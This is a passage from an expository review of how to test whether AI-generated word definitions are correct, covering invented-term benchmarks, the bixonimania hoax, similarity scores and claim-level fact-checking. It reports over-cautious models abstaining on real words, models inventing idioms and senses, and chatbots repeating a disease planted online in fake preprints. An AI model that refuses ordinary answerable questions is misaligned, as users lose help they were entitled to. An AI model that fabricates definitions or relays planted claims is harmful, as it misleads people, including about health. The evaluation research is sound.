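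All 200 expressions in this test were fake, so a model that rejected every Persian idiom would have scored perfectly. Including real idioms would have shown how much of GPT-4.1's success came from knowledge and how much from caution.

In another test, Hosseini and colleagues gave models a meaning and asked for a real idiom that expressed it. GPT-4.1 replied with an invented expression or a literal phrase 20.5% of the time. One model, asked for an idiom about someone who feels superior to others, offered "a mouse in a haystack", which is not a Persian idiom. Qwen3-235B failed 69.5% of the time, even though it had been one of the better models at rejecting invented idioms.

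### The cost of abstaining

In PhantomBench, the models that abstained most often on invented concepts (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more on common real ones, so some of their apparent skill at recognizing invented concepts may be general reluctance to answer. GPT-3.5 could also be too cautious, since all 16 words on which it abstained in the test by Pham and colleagues were in Merriam-Webster.

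The share of abstentions that are mistaken depends heavily on how often people ask about terms that do not exist. Suppose that a model abstains on 90% of invented terms and 5% of real ones, and that 10 of every 1,000 requests concern invented terms. It would abstain on nine of those ten requests, but also on about 50 of the 990 about real terms, so about five of every six abstentions would be mistaken. These figures are illustrative, since neither PhantomBench nor HypoTermQA measured what users ask.

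Abstaining on a real term is not always a loss, because a model that barely knows the term might have defined it wrongly. The model can also do better than a bare refusal by saying that it does not recognise the term and then giving a tentative reading of its parts. Jung and Gonen count such an answer as an abstention, so their benchmark does not reward a model for leaving out a useful guess.

The wording of the abstention also matters. A model that replies "this term does not exist" rather than "I don't know this term" is wrong if the word is real, and could persuade someone to give up on a correct regional word or a new piece of slang. PhantomBench accepts both replies, which is reasonable for invented terms, but its scores therefore don't capture a difference that matters for real ones.

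### When a source exists but is false

Many chatbots can now search the web before answering. Jung and Gonen observed that this often helps Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude to abstain, probably because a search for an invented term finds nothing. They also note that search is less useful for rare terms and for languages with less material online, and that some hospitals and government agencies may not allow it for privacy or security reasons. PhantomBench tested the models without search, so its rates may be higher than what users of these chatbots would see.

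Search is a much weaker defence if someone has already put a false definition online. In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented a disease called bixonimania, which supposedly discoloured the eyelids of people exposed to blue light. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online without peer review).

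The team left many clues. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser". One of the preprints, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial on "made-up individuals" and credits its funding to a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a character in *The Simpsons*. It gives the wavelengths of "blue light" as 500–700 nanometres, which spans green to red. It also refers to skin types Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I to VI.

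Chatbots repeated the claims anyway. Smithsonian magazine, drawing on a report by Chris Stokel-Walker in *Nature*, gives examples from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit the condition. Some of these answers were responses to direct questions about bixonimania, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids.

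In an interview with Scientific American, published as *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström described the second kind in more detail. When given only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after the user had ruled these out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. Neither article gives the number of questions or the share of answers that repeated the hoax, so the case shows that the error can happen but not how often.

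The source of the chatbots' information about the disease is also uncertain. Osmanovic Thunström planned the experiment around Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers use to train language models. But the answers from April 2024 came within weeks of the first blog post, and training a new model usually takes much longer. At least some of those answers more likely came from a live web search.

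*Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), published in a peer-reviewed journal, then described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of a real condition. The journal later retracted the paper. Osmanovic Thunström told *Scientific American* that this citation made the disease look more credible to the chatbots. The preprint server withdrew the paper by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024) on 10 April 2026, nearly two years after posting it and days after *Nature* published its report.

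Bixonimania differs from the terms in PhantomBench because people supplied its definition and the chatbots passed it on. Gemini's claim about blue light counts as true under Liu and colleagues' scheme if the reference world includes the preprints and no policy excludes them. A checker would find the claim supported by its source. The error is trusting that source, and an automated fact-checker that trusts it too will make the same error.

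More searching does not necessarily solve this problem. A search for "entermolecule chemistry" finds nothing, which is a good reason to abstain. But a search for bixonimania in mid-2024 could have found a preprint with an abstract, a control group and statistically significant results. The abstract contains the impossible wavelengths and skin types, but the plainest admissions appear only in the body of the paper. A chatbot that read only the abstract would have needed some knowledge of optics or dermatology to detect the errors, and one that read the whole paper would still have had to give the jokes more weight than the scientific format.

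Searches for bixonimania now also return reports of the hoax, and the word has its own Wikipedia article. It therefore has a correct definition, as a fictitious disease that researchers invented to test chatbots. A model would now be wrong to say the term does not exist, so anyone who reuses an old list of invented terms has to check first that the terms are still meaningless.

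## Can similarity to a dictionary entry show that a definition is correct?

As the eclipse example showed, a wrong definition can resemble a reference entry more closely than a correct one. Researchers still score generated definitions by similarity because a computer can calculate thousands of scores quickly and anyone can reproduce them. The scores can help researchers compare models or pick out definitions for a person to check. But a judge has to compare a definition's meaning with that of the reference entry to decide whether the definition is correct.

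### The first similarity scores

The practice goes back to Noraset and colleagues, who wanted to test word embeddings, the lists of numbers that a program learns from the contexts in which words occur. They reasoned that if an embedding captured a word's meaning, a network should be able to turn it into a definition. To score the definitions, they used BLEU, a measure from machine translation that compares a program's output with a human reference.

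They also calculated BLEU for real dictionary definitions, and a definition of the wrong word in the reference dictionary's style scored higher on average than a definition of the right word in another dictionary's style. With WordNet as the reference, GCIDE's definition of the same word averaged 21.15 out of 100, while WordNet's definition of a different word, the one with the most similar embedding, averaged 27.42. With GCIDE as the reference, the averages were 27.90 for the right word and 33.22 for the wrong one.

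Even the network given random numbers instead of embeddings, which defined "creek" as "to make a loud noise", scored 20.05 against WordNet, almost as high as GCIDE. By contrast, six people who ranked four definitions for each of 50 words put the dictionary's own definition first 58% of the time and the neighbouring word's definition first only 16% of the time.

### Counting shared words

BLEU counts how many of the words in a generated definition also occur in the reference. It does the same for pairs of adjacent words and for runs of three and four. Each word or run in the reference can match only once, so a definition cannot gain by repeating "the". If *p*₁ is the share of single words that match, *p*₂ the share of pairs, and so on, then

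BLEU = *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

The factor *B* penalises generated definitions that are shorter than the reference. For these it is exp(1 − *r*/*c*), where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* the length of the generated definition; otherwise it is 1. The score runs from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100.

The eclipse definitions show what scores well under this formula. The reference is again "an event in which the Moon passes between the Earth and the Sun", which has 13 words and 12 pairs of adjacent words.

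| Definition to check | Verdict | Words | Pairs | Threes | Fours | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| an event in which the Earth passes between the Moon and the Sun | Wrong | 13/13 | 10/12 | 5/11 | 2/10 | 0.52 |
| an event in which a body passes between the Earth and the Sun | Too broad | 11/13 | 9/12 | 7/11 | 5/10 | 0.67 |
| blocking of sunlight by the lunar disc, for viewers on our planet | Correct | 1/12 | 0/11 | 0/10 | 0/9 | 0 |

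When the Moon and the Earth are swapped, every word still occurs in the reference, and so does every word pair except "Earth passes" and "Moon and". The correct paraphrase scores zero because a zero in any of the four shares makes their product zero. Many programs replace such zeros with a small number, a technique called smoothing, but the score stays very low.

No cut-off could accept the correct definition and reject the other two. Adding more references would solve only half of the problem. If the checker added the paraphrase to its references, the paraphrase would score 1, but the swapped definition would still score at least 0.52.

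Similarity scores also undervalue correct text in practice. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compares BLEU with human ratings of translations of Galen, an ancient physician who wrote in Greek. One of Claude's translations received a near-perfect 97.9 from human evaluators but a BLEU score of 13.8 out of 100. One of ChatGPT's received 95.7 from the evaluators and a BLEU score of 9.1. Having only one reference translation may have widened the gap.

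### Comparing word vectors

Researchers have tried to deal with synonyms by comparing numerical representations of words instead of their spelling. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars" and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

Their alternative uses BERT, a language model from Google, to convert each word or part of a word into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector depends on the surrounding text, so "bank" has different numbers in a sentence about rivers and in one about money. The program measures the similarity of two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. It then pairs each word in the reference with the most similar word in the generated text, and does the same in reverse.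 For a reference with vectors *x*₁ to *x*ₘ and a generated text with vectors *y*₁ to *y*ₙ,

*R* = (1/*m*) ∑ᵢ maxⱼ cos(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

*P* = (1/*n*) ∑ⱼ maxᵢ cos(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*R* (recall) is high if the generated text covers the reference, *P* (precision) is high if the generated text adds little else, and *F* combines the two. In practice, the raw scores fall within a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version, (*F* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the average score for random pairs of sentences.

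This should raise the eclipse paraphrase's score, because "lunar" can now match "Moon". It is less useful for detecting the swapped definition. If every word had one fixed vector, each word in the swapped definition would perfectly match the same word in the dictionary entry, and the score would be exactly 1. BERT's vectors vary with context, so the score falls below 1, but only as much as swapping "Earth" and "Moon" changes the vectors.

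Zhang and colleagues tested this weakness with pairs of sentences in which swapped words can change the meaning, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a true paraphrase scored higher than a false one, where guessing would give 50%. On ordinary pairs of questions from the website Quora, the figure was 71% for BLEU and 76% for BERTScore. On the pairs with swapped words, it fell to 53% for BLEU and 69% for BERTScore.

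BERTScore therefore made fewer errors, but it still scored a false paraphrase above a true one about three times in ten. A version of BERT trained on similar swaps reached 83%. The vectors therefore contain more information about word order than BERTScore's simple matching uses.

Opposites can also have similar embeddings, because embeddings mainly record how people use a word, and opposites often occur in similar contexts. When Noraset and colleagues looked up the word with the embedding closest to that of "feminine", its definition was about males. They classed 8.6% of their network's errors as opposites and thought the embeddings were probably the cause. Two related words can therefore have very similar vectors even when one could not replace the other.

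The same caution applies to scores that compare whole definitions. Pham and colleagues, like Muridan, converted each definition into a single vector. GPT-4o's average of 0.51 on Indonesian words therefore means only that its definitions were moderately similar to the dictionary's, not that 51% of them were correct.

*Adapting Definition Modeling for New Languages* (2025), which deals with Belarusian, notes that BERTScore is only as useful as the vectors behind it, and these may be poor for languages with little written text. It still uses BERTScore and BLEU because they are the usual measures. Huang and colleagues also report both for Chinese buzzwords, but warn that they are "easily misled by surface-level similarities".

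### Good scores without the meaning

An extreme example comes from a 2022 competition that Mickus, van Deemter and colleagues organised and describe in *Semeval-2022 Task 1*. Teams received embeddings of words in five languages, but not the words themselves, and had to generate the definitions. The organisers scored these definitions with two versions of BLEU and with MoverScore, another measure that compares vectors.

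In *Edinburgh at SemEval-2022 Task 1*, Chen and Zhao (2022) suspected that their BLEU scores meant little, so they submitted one meaningless string per language as the definition of every word. Each string combined the most frequent pair of symbols or words in the training definitions with the most frequent single one. The English string was a comma, the word "or" and a full stop. It scored 3.06 out of 100 on the main version of BLEU, while their actual model scored at most 3.01. The French string was two brackets and a full stop, and it ranked first among all the teams' entries on that measure.

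Chen and Zhao then removed punctuation and common words such as "the" from a set of English definitions and their references. Their model's score fell from 3.31 to 0.39, and to zero when smoothing was also removed. Almost all the apparent similarity had come from punctuation, common words and smoothing.

MoverScore did rate the nonsense strings lower than the team's model, with -0.004 for the English string and about 0.10 for the model. But fluent false definitions were the more common problem, and they are much harder to reject than a string of punctuation. Another team checked 200 of its own definitions by hand and found that 52% were irrelevant and a further 23.5% were too vague.

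The failures of these systems are evidence about the scores, not about the accuracy of current models, because the systems were small and had little training data. Mickus and colleagues concluded that the measures were "rife with caveats".

Segonne and Mickus (2023) examined a better system in *Generating Definitions With Little to No Semantics*. They trained BART, Facebook's language model, on definitions from Wiktionary, the volunteer-written online dictionary, and gave it each headword in an example sentence. They then rated 800 of its definitions by hand on scales from 1 to 5. Fluency averaged 4.37, but factuality, which required the right facts and no others, averaged only 2.69.

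Much of the model's success came from the form of the headword. It defined "clacky" as "Resembling or characteristic of clacking" and "flaglet" as "A small flag", which takes the meaning of the endings but little information about the words themselves. More than a third of the definitions followed such patterns. The model failed when it misidentified the parts of a word, as when it defined "unsatined" as "Not stained". When Segonne and Mickus removed the headwords from the example sentences, the average BLEU score for the more frequent words fell from 9.1 to 5.7 out of 100.

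They also compared several automatic scores with their own ratings of factuality. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.28 for BLEU and 0.37 for BERTScore. Similarity to the dictionary was therefore somewhat informative about correctness, but not enough to judge a single definition. One fluent output defined "lining" as "The outer layer of a garment", while Wiktionary defines it as a covering for the inside surface.

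### Judging each sense by a rubric

A better method is to give the judge the reference entry and ask which senses it shares with the generated one. Ide, Nohejl and colleagues developed a method of this kind in *Towards Automated Lexicography*. They first built a set of 325 Japanese headwords with 546 senses, covering both common and fairly rare words. One of the researchers wrote the reference definitions in simple vocabulary, and a professional lexicographer who had worked on a major Japanese dictionary reviewed and corrected them.

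The judge, which can be a person or a language model, gives four scores from 0 to 100:

- Precision is the share of the generated definitions that correctly describe a sense in the reference entry.
- Recall is the share of the senses in the reference entry that the generated definitions cover.
- Sense specificity is the share of the generated senses that remain after the judge merges those that overlap. It penalises the "false polysemy" that Jakubíček and Rundell found in ChatGPT's entries.
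- Guideline compliance is the share of the definitions that follow the dictionary's rules on style.

The judge does not have to match definitions one to one, because good dictionaries divide senses differently. For example, one learner's dictionary has a single definition of "money" and another has several. Precision and recall also distinguish adding a false sense from leaving out a real one, two errors that a single similarity score would mix.

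To test the method, Ide and colleagues had GPT-4o define 100 of the headwords. Four native speakers and two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the definitions. The speakers found faults in four of the reference entries, such as leaving out a common meaning, so the researchers dropped those words from the test. They also excluded the speaker who agreed least with the other three.

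They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares the order in which two judges rank the same items. For any two headwords, the judges agree if both give the higher score to the same one. If *C* is the number of pairs on which they agree and *D* the number on which they disagree, then, without ties,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and -1 means they are opposite. The table gives the average agreement with the three remaining speakers. Ide and colleagues tried two versions of BLEU and six of BERTScore, and the table shows the best result for each column.

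| Judge or measure | Precision | Recall | Sense specificity | Guideline compliance | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.563 | 0.539 | 0.468 | 0.919 | 0.674 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.483 | 0.256 | 0.468 | 0.919 | 0.556 |
| Another person | 0.533 | 0.465 | 0.532 | 0.838 | 0.577 |
| BERTScore (best version) | 0.160 | 0.190 | 0.227 | 0.203 | 0.329 |
| BLEU (best version) | 0.097 | 0.073 | 0.269 | 0.114 | 0.312 |

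Precision matters most for detecting wrong definitions. If there were no ties, GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.563 would mean that it ordered about 78% of the pairs as a person did, while BLEU's 0.097 would mean about 55%, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. These percentages are rough because many words have only one or two senses, which probably makes ties common. One version of BERTScore had a slightly negative correlation with human scores for precision (-0.113).

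The comparison is somewhat unfair to BLEU and BERTScore, which were not designed to measure these four qualities separately. But a researcher who uses either one to decide whether definitions are correct is using it to measure precision. With only 96 words, the difference between GPT-5.5 and the human judges is too small to show that the model judges better. Excluding the least consistent speaker also raised the human figures.

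These results do not show how many wrong definitions GPT-5.5 would catch. Tau measures whether two judges rank definitions in a similar order, so a judge can do well on it and still accept some false definitions. The test also contained few bad entries, since the average score across the four criteria was 87 out of 100 from GPT-5.5 and between 87 and 89 from the three speakers. Claude's much lower agreement on recall suggests that the choice of model matters even when the models have the same rubric and reference. GPT-5.5 was scoring the work of an older model from the same company, which might have influenced its judgments.

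### How the models compared with Wiktionary

Ide and colleagues then used GPT-5.5 to score definitions of the 250 headwords they had set aside for testing. They gave each model five sample entries beforehand.

| Source of the definitions | Precision | Recall | Sense specificity | Senses per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.1 | 93.5 | 93.3 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4 | 98.4 | 86.2 | 2.5 |
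| Qwen3.6-27B | 87.5 | 78.3 | 78.2 | 1.6 |
| Swallow 70B | 66.1 | 59.2 | 81.6 | 1.6 |
| Wiktionary | 72.3 | 94.8 | 80.7 | 3.6 |

Claude's precision was 92.1 and Wiktionary's was 72.3, but an accurate Wiktionary definition would lower its score if it gave an old or specialised sense missing from the reference entries. Those entries left out senses that most native speakers today would not recognise, and averaged only 1.7 senses per word. Wiktionary listed more than twice as many, up to 22 for one word. Its score therefore does not mean that 28% of its definitions were false.

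The models were instructed to leave out such senses, which is a reasonable choice for a learner's dictionary, but Wiktionary's editors were not. The gap therefore shows that Claude was better at writing this kind of dictionary, but it is weak evidence about which source contains more errors. GPT-5.5's lower precision may have a similar explanation, since it also listed more senses than the reference.

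Some of the extra senses, however, were errors. Claude's entry for *ōkii*, "big", included a sense for a person's mind or attitude, "not worrying about small things". The reference did not include this sense, and Ide and colleagues found that the word does not have it in modern Japanese. They suspect that the model confused *ōkii* with the word for "broad", because a Japanese expression that literally means "having a broad heart" describes someone who does not worry about small things. They describe such errors as rare but still recommend human review.

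An invented sense like this one is hard to detect with a single similarity score for the whole entry, because the other definitions of "big" may match the reference closely enough to keep the average high. A judge who checks each sense separately would look for this one in the reference and not find it.

The rubric also seems to tolerate changes in wording. Ide and colleagues had Claude rewrite its definitions to remove difficult words. In the definition of "cloth", for example, "weaving" threads became "combining" them. The share of definitions that used only simple vocabulary rose from 91.4% to 98.9%, while precision stayed at 92.1. This is consistent with the rubric measuring meaning, although GPT-5.5 could also have overlooked small losses of accuracy.

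### Uses for similarity scores

Similarity scores are more reliable for comparing systems than for judging individual texts, because errors in the scores of single sentences tend to cancel out over thousands of sentences. In the translation data that Zhang and colleagues analysed, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.97 across 16 German-to-English systems, but only 0.42 across individual sentences. The two figures use different statistics, so the size of the gap is approximate.

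This may not hold for definitions, which can differ more in wording than translations of the same sentence. Descriptions of photographs are perhaps a closer comparison, because people can also write them in many correct ways. When Zhang and colleagues compared twelve systems that wrote such descriptions, BLEU had almost no correlation with human judgments (-0.02), even with about five references for each picture. BERTScore's recall had a correlation of 0.89, but its precision did no better than BLEU.

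The scores are most useful when the reference and the style of the definitions stay the same and only one thing about the model changes. For example, BLEU fell when Segonne and Mickus removed the headwords, which showed that their model depended on the form of the word, although the score could not show which definitions were correct.

Checkers can also use low scores to decide which definitions to read first, as Pham and colleagues did, but they should read a random sample of the high-scoring ones too.

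A nearly word-for-word match may also mean that the model has memorised the reference entry. In that case, the definition is probably as accurate as the entry, but it is poor evidence that the model could define a word it had not seen in a dictionary.

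## How is a definition broken into statements that can be checked one by one?

A checker can also split a definition into atomic claims and look for evidence for each one. Usually, a language model splits the text into claims, a search program retrieves passages that may support or contradict each claim, and a judge reads the passages and labels the claims. The score is the share of claims that have support. Researchers developed this procedure for biographies and other long answers, but it also suits definitions because even a one-sentence definition usually makes several claims.

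### FActScore

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) applied the procedure to biographies of 183 people, using Wikipedia as the source of truth. ChatGPT's sentences averaged 4.4 claims each, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, which a single verdict per sentence would have hidden.

For an answer *y* that makes the set of claims *A*, the score is

*f*(*y*) = (1/|*A*|) ∑ₐ *s*(*a*)

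where |*A*| is the number of claims and *s*(*a*) is 1 if the source supports claim *a* and 0 if it does not. A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it answers. Abstentions do not count, so a model that answers only easy prompts can get a high score.

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and the search-based system Perplexity 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became less well known. All three systems are long out of date.

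Some of the unsupported claims behind a score of 58.3% may be true, because "unsupported" includes claims on which the source is silent. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims and found that 13 were each contradicted by a single sentence in Wikipedia. For another seven, they had to read the whole page, often to confirm that it did not mention something it should have mentioned if the claim were true. One such claim was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Three of the 30 were the annotators' mistakes.

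The formula also depends on three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies fit these assumptions fairly well, but the claims in a definition do not matter equally, because a single one often decides whether the definition is right.

### Splitting a text without losing its meaning

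A claim such as "it lasts a few minutes" cannot be checked without knowing what "it" refers to. The SAFE method (Wei et al., 2024) therefore rewrites each claim to make sense on its own. It then drops claims that seem irrelevant and checks the rest with Google Search instead of Wikipedia.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that SAFE's relevance check discarded some claims that were worth checking, and that its splitting step could count the same information more than once. For example, from one sentence about Longwood House, SAFE extracted the claims that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world.

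Song and colleagues' method, VeriScore, extracts only claims that evidence could support or refute, and skips advice, opinions and fiction. Each claim describes one event or state and keeps details such as the time and place. The model that extracts the claims also reads the neighbouring sentences, so the method needs no separate rewriting step. Three people compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time. However, the comparison left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of the claims they disliked.

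Even with better claims, the evidence was often inconclusive. When people checked 320 claims that VeriScore had extracted against Google results, they found support for 55%, a contradiction for only 2.8%, and inconclusive evidence for the rest. VeriScore still counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported.

The method is still in use, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5. It is slow on long texts. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that checking a typical 14-sentence answer takes about 60 searches and model calls, or around 100 seconds. A short definition would need far fewer searches and calls.

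Keeping details together also means that one wrong detail makes the whole claim count as unsupported. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a population figure for France that holds only for a certain year and excludes the overseas departments. Its method stores the core statement as a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches the year and the exclusion as separate qualifiers. It then scores each part and marks the one that is wrong.

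Suppose a model defines hepatitis as "inflammation of the kidney", when it is inflammation of the liver. VeriScore would probably treat this as one unsupported claim and give it 0%. TriQua could count "hepatitis is an inflammation" as supported and the qualifier "of the kidney" as unsupported, and give the definition 50%. For the definition as a whole, 0% is the better score, but TriQua would show an editor which words to correct.

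On 157 of the biographies ChatGPT wrote for the FActScore study, TriQua's scores differed from those based on human labels by about 8 percentage points on average, and VeriScore's by about 9. The improvement is small, and the test did not include definitions.

Current models rarely misstate a text when they split it into claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a check of 410 extracted claims, in which only one misrepresented the original and another 13 needed context to make sense.

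But a set of accurate statements can still leave out the connection between them. Song and colleagues discuss the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker could confirm both the victory and the reputation without confirming that the victory strengthened the reputation. Many definitions depend on such a connection, especially those of diseases, where the cause may distinguish one condition from another.

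### A useless definition that scores 75%

A longer version of the swapped eclipse definition contains four claims: "A solar eclipse is an astronomical event in which the Earth passes between the Moon and the Sun. It can be partial, and looking at it without eye protection can damage your eyes."

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A solar eclipse is an astronomical event | True |
| In a solar eclipse, the Earth passes between the Moon and the Sun | False |
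| A solar eclipse can be partial | True |
| Looking at a solar eclipse without eye protection can damage your eyes | True |

Three of the four claims are true, so the definition scores 75% even if the judge makes no mistakes. But the false claim is the one that is supposed to explain what a solar eclipse is. Adding ten true but minor facts would raise the score to 93%, and deleting the false claim instead would raise it to 100%, although the text would then no longer define a solar eclipse.

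*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in a large test. GPT-4o answered 6,733 queries and then produced two altered versions of each answer, one with the most important information removed and one with it falsified. For example, it falsified an answer about Geronimo's tribe by changing "Apache" to "Sioux".

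Wanner and colleagues also had GPT-4o label each claim as vital, okay or less important, so they could score the vital ones separately. They measured omissions against a list of vital facts drawn from source documents. The table gives the averages for queries with a single answer, which most resemble requests for a definition.

| Measure | Original answer | Key information missing | Key information false |
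|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Share of vital claims with support | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Share of vital facts included | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Answers with at least one unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

FActScore fell by only six points when the key information was false, and it did not fall when that information was missing. Looking only at vital claims made the false answers much easier to detect. The strictest rule, which rejects an answer if any vital claim lacks support, caught about 90% of them but also rejected 45% of the original answers. Some of these rejections may have been correct, since the originals were unedited GPT-4o answers, but a rule that rejects so many would leave an editor with many definitions to recheck.

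Weighting the claims does not help catch definitions that are too broad, because every claim in such a definition can be true of the headword. A checker could also test the reversed claim, such as "every event in which a body passes between the Earth and the Sun is a solar eclipse", which is false because Venus passes between them during a transit.

### Measuring what a definition leaves out

The share of supported claims measures precision. Min and colleagues acknowledged that it does not measure omissions. Their example is a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but does not explain how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

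SAFE and VeriScore try to measure recall too, by setting a target number of supported claims, *K*. If *S* is the number of supported claims in an answer and *P* is its precision, then

*R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1)

F1@*K* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

and F1@*K* is 0 if no claim has support. VeriScore sets *K* to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under test. The choice of target can change a model's score a great deal. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with a target of 64 claims but only 66.4 with a target of 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but scored only 73.5 with the lower target.

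This is a poor measure for definitions because shorter ones are often better. It also counts supported claims whether or not the reader needs them, so a definition could reach the target by including trivial facts.

A more direct approach is to list the facts that a good answer should contain and check how many of them it includes. *VeriFact* (2025) introduced a set of questions with such reference facts. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, also gave each fact a weight, based on a model's ratings of how relevant it is to the question and how central to the topic. If *wₖ* is the weight of fact *k*, and *cₖ* is 1 if the answer covers it and 0 if not,

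weighted recall = ∑ₖ *wₖcₖ* / ∑ₖ *wₖ*

Jafari and colleagues concluded that models do better on precision than on recall, but three of the six models had higher recall than precision on one of the three test sets.

Their figures also show how much measured precision depends on the reference. GPT-4o-mini's biographies of the people in the FActScore study had a precision of 13.3%, compared with the 58.3% that Min and colleagues reported for ChatGPT in 2023. GPT-4o-mini is unlikely to have been that much worse. The judge worked from retrieved passages that yielded an average of 11 facts per person, and it labelled most claims as unsupported rather than contradicted. Many of those claims were probably true but absent from the passages.

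*MAD-Fact* (2025) instead collects reference answers from several models and gives more weight to facts that more of them mention. This takes little work, but a popular misconception would also receive a high weight. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) includes a simpler method, asking a language model directly what a text has left out.

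Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, combine weights with a penalty for contradictions. Their benchmark, GAMUT, sorts the facts for each question into three tiers: answer-critical, valuable and context. The judge decides whether an answer meets, partially meets, misses or contradicts each one. If *M*, *H*, *N* and *C* are the numbers of facts with these four verdicts, the score for a tier is

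*s* = (*M* + 0.5*H* − 2*C*) / (*M* + *H* + *N* + 2*C*)

The total is a weighted average of the three tiers, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The half credit would suit a definition that is correct but too broad.

The eclipse example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose the Moon's position is answer-critical, the facts that an eclipse is an astronomical event and that it can be partial are valuable, and the warning about eyes is context. The target for F1@*K* is four claims.

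| Definition | Precision | F1@4 | GAMUT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four claims, all correct | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Defining claim missing, other three correct | 100% | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Defining claim false, other three correct | 75% | 0.75 | −0.20 |
| Only "an astronomical event in which the Moon passes between the Earth and the Sun" | 100% | 0.67 | 0.75 |

F1@4 ranks the short, correct definition last, below the false one that misplaces the Earth. GAMUT's scoring ranks the false definition last and the short one second. GAMUT's ranking depends on someone having marked the right fact as critical. This is easier for a definition than for a biography because the reference entry usually states the defining feature.

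GAMUT's 1,813 questions are about photographs, mostly taken with smart glasses, and do not test definitions. A typical question is what a dish is and how to prepare it. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. Chen and colleagues had used the same model to draft the questions and the lists of facts, which might have given it an advantage, although human annotators reviewed both.

### Definitions that are missing from the source

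A summary of medical research for the general public often explains terms that the original paper does not define. If a summary adds that a bronchodilator is a drug that opens the airways, a checker who has only the paper's abstract will find no support for this, even though it is true.

*PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) measured how common such additions are. Annotators trained in biomedical science labeled 2,740 sentences from 200 human-written plain-language summaries. They classed 44% (1,213) as explanations that added something to the abstract, and about two-thirds of these had no matching sentence in the abstract. Only 82 of the explanations were definitions. Most of the others gave background or described methods and results.

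PlainQAFact first uses a small language model to classify a sentence as either simplifying the abstract or adding an explanation. For explanations, it also retrieves passages from medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work. It then picks out a key phrase in the sentence, writes a question that the phrase answers, and looks for an answer in the sources. It compares that answer with the original phrase using BERTScore.

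For the swapped eclipse, the question might be "What passes between the Moon and the Sun?" This question isolates the disputed word, so the error is not obscured by the rest of the definition. But the last step is still a similarity score, which may not clearly distinguish "Earth" from "Moon".

To test the method, You and Guo had GPT-4o write a false version of each summary, then measured how often a true summary scored higher than a false one. Guessing would give 50%. For summaries made up only of explanations, the method reached 73% with the abstract alone and 81% when it also used the textbooks and StatPearls. In a similar test, asking GPT-4o for a verdict reached 89%, compared with 83% for PlainQAFact, but GPT-4o's scores varied much more between runs.

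PlainQAFact did much worse on summaries written by language models, scoring 66%, lower than all but one of the other methods. You and Guo attribute this partly to the test set, which had incomplete labels and only 33 false summaries. Still, its best results come from errors that GPT-4o was prompted to insert, which may be easier to detect than the mistakes models make unprompted.

### Checking a definition against an ontology

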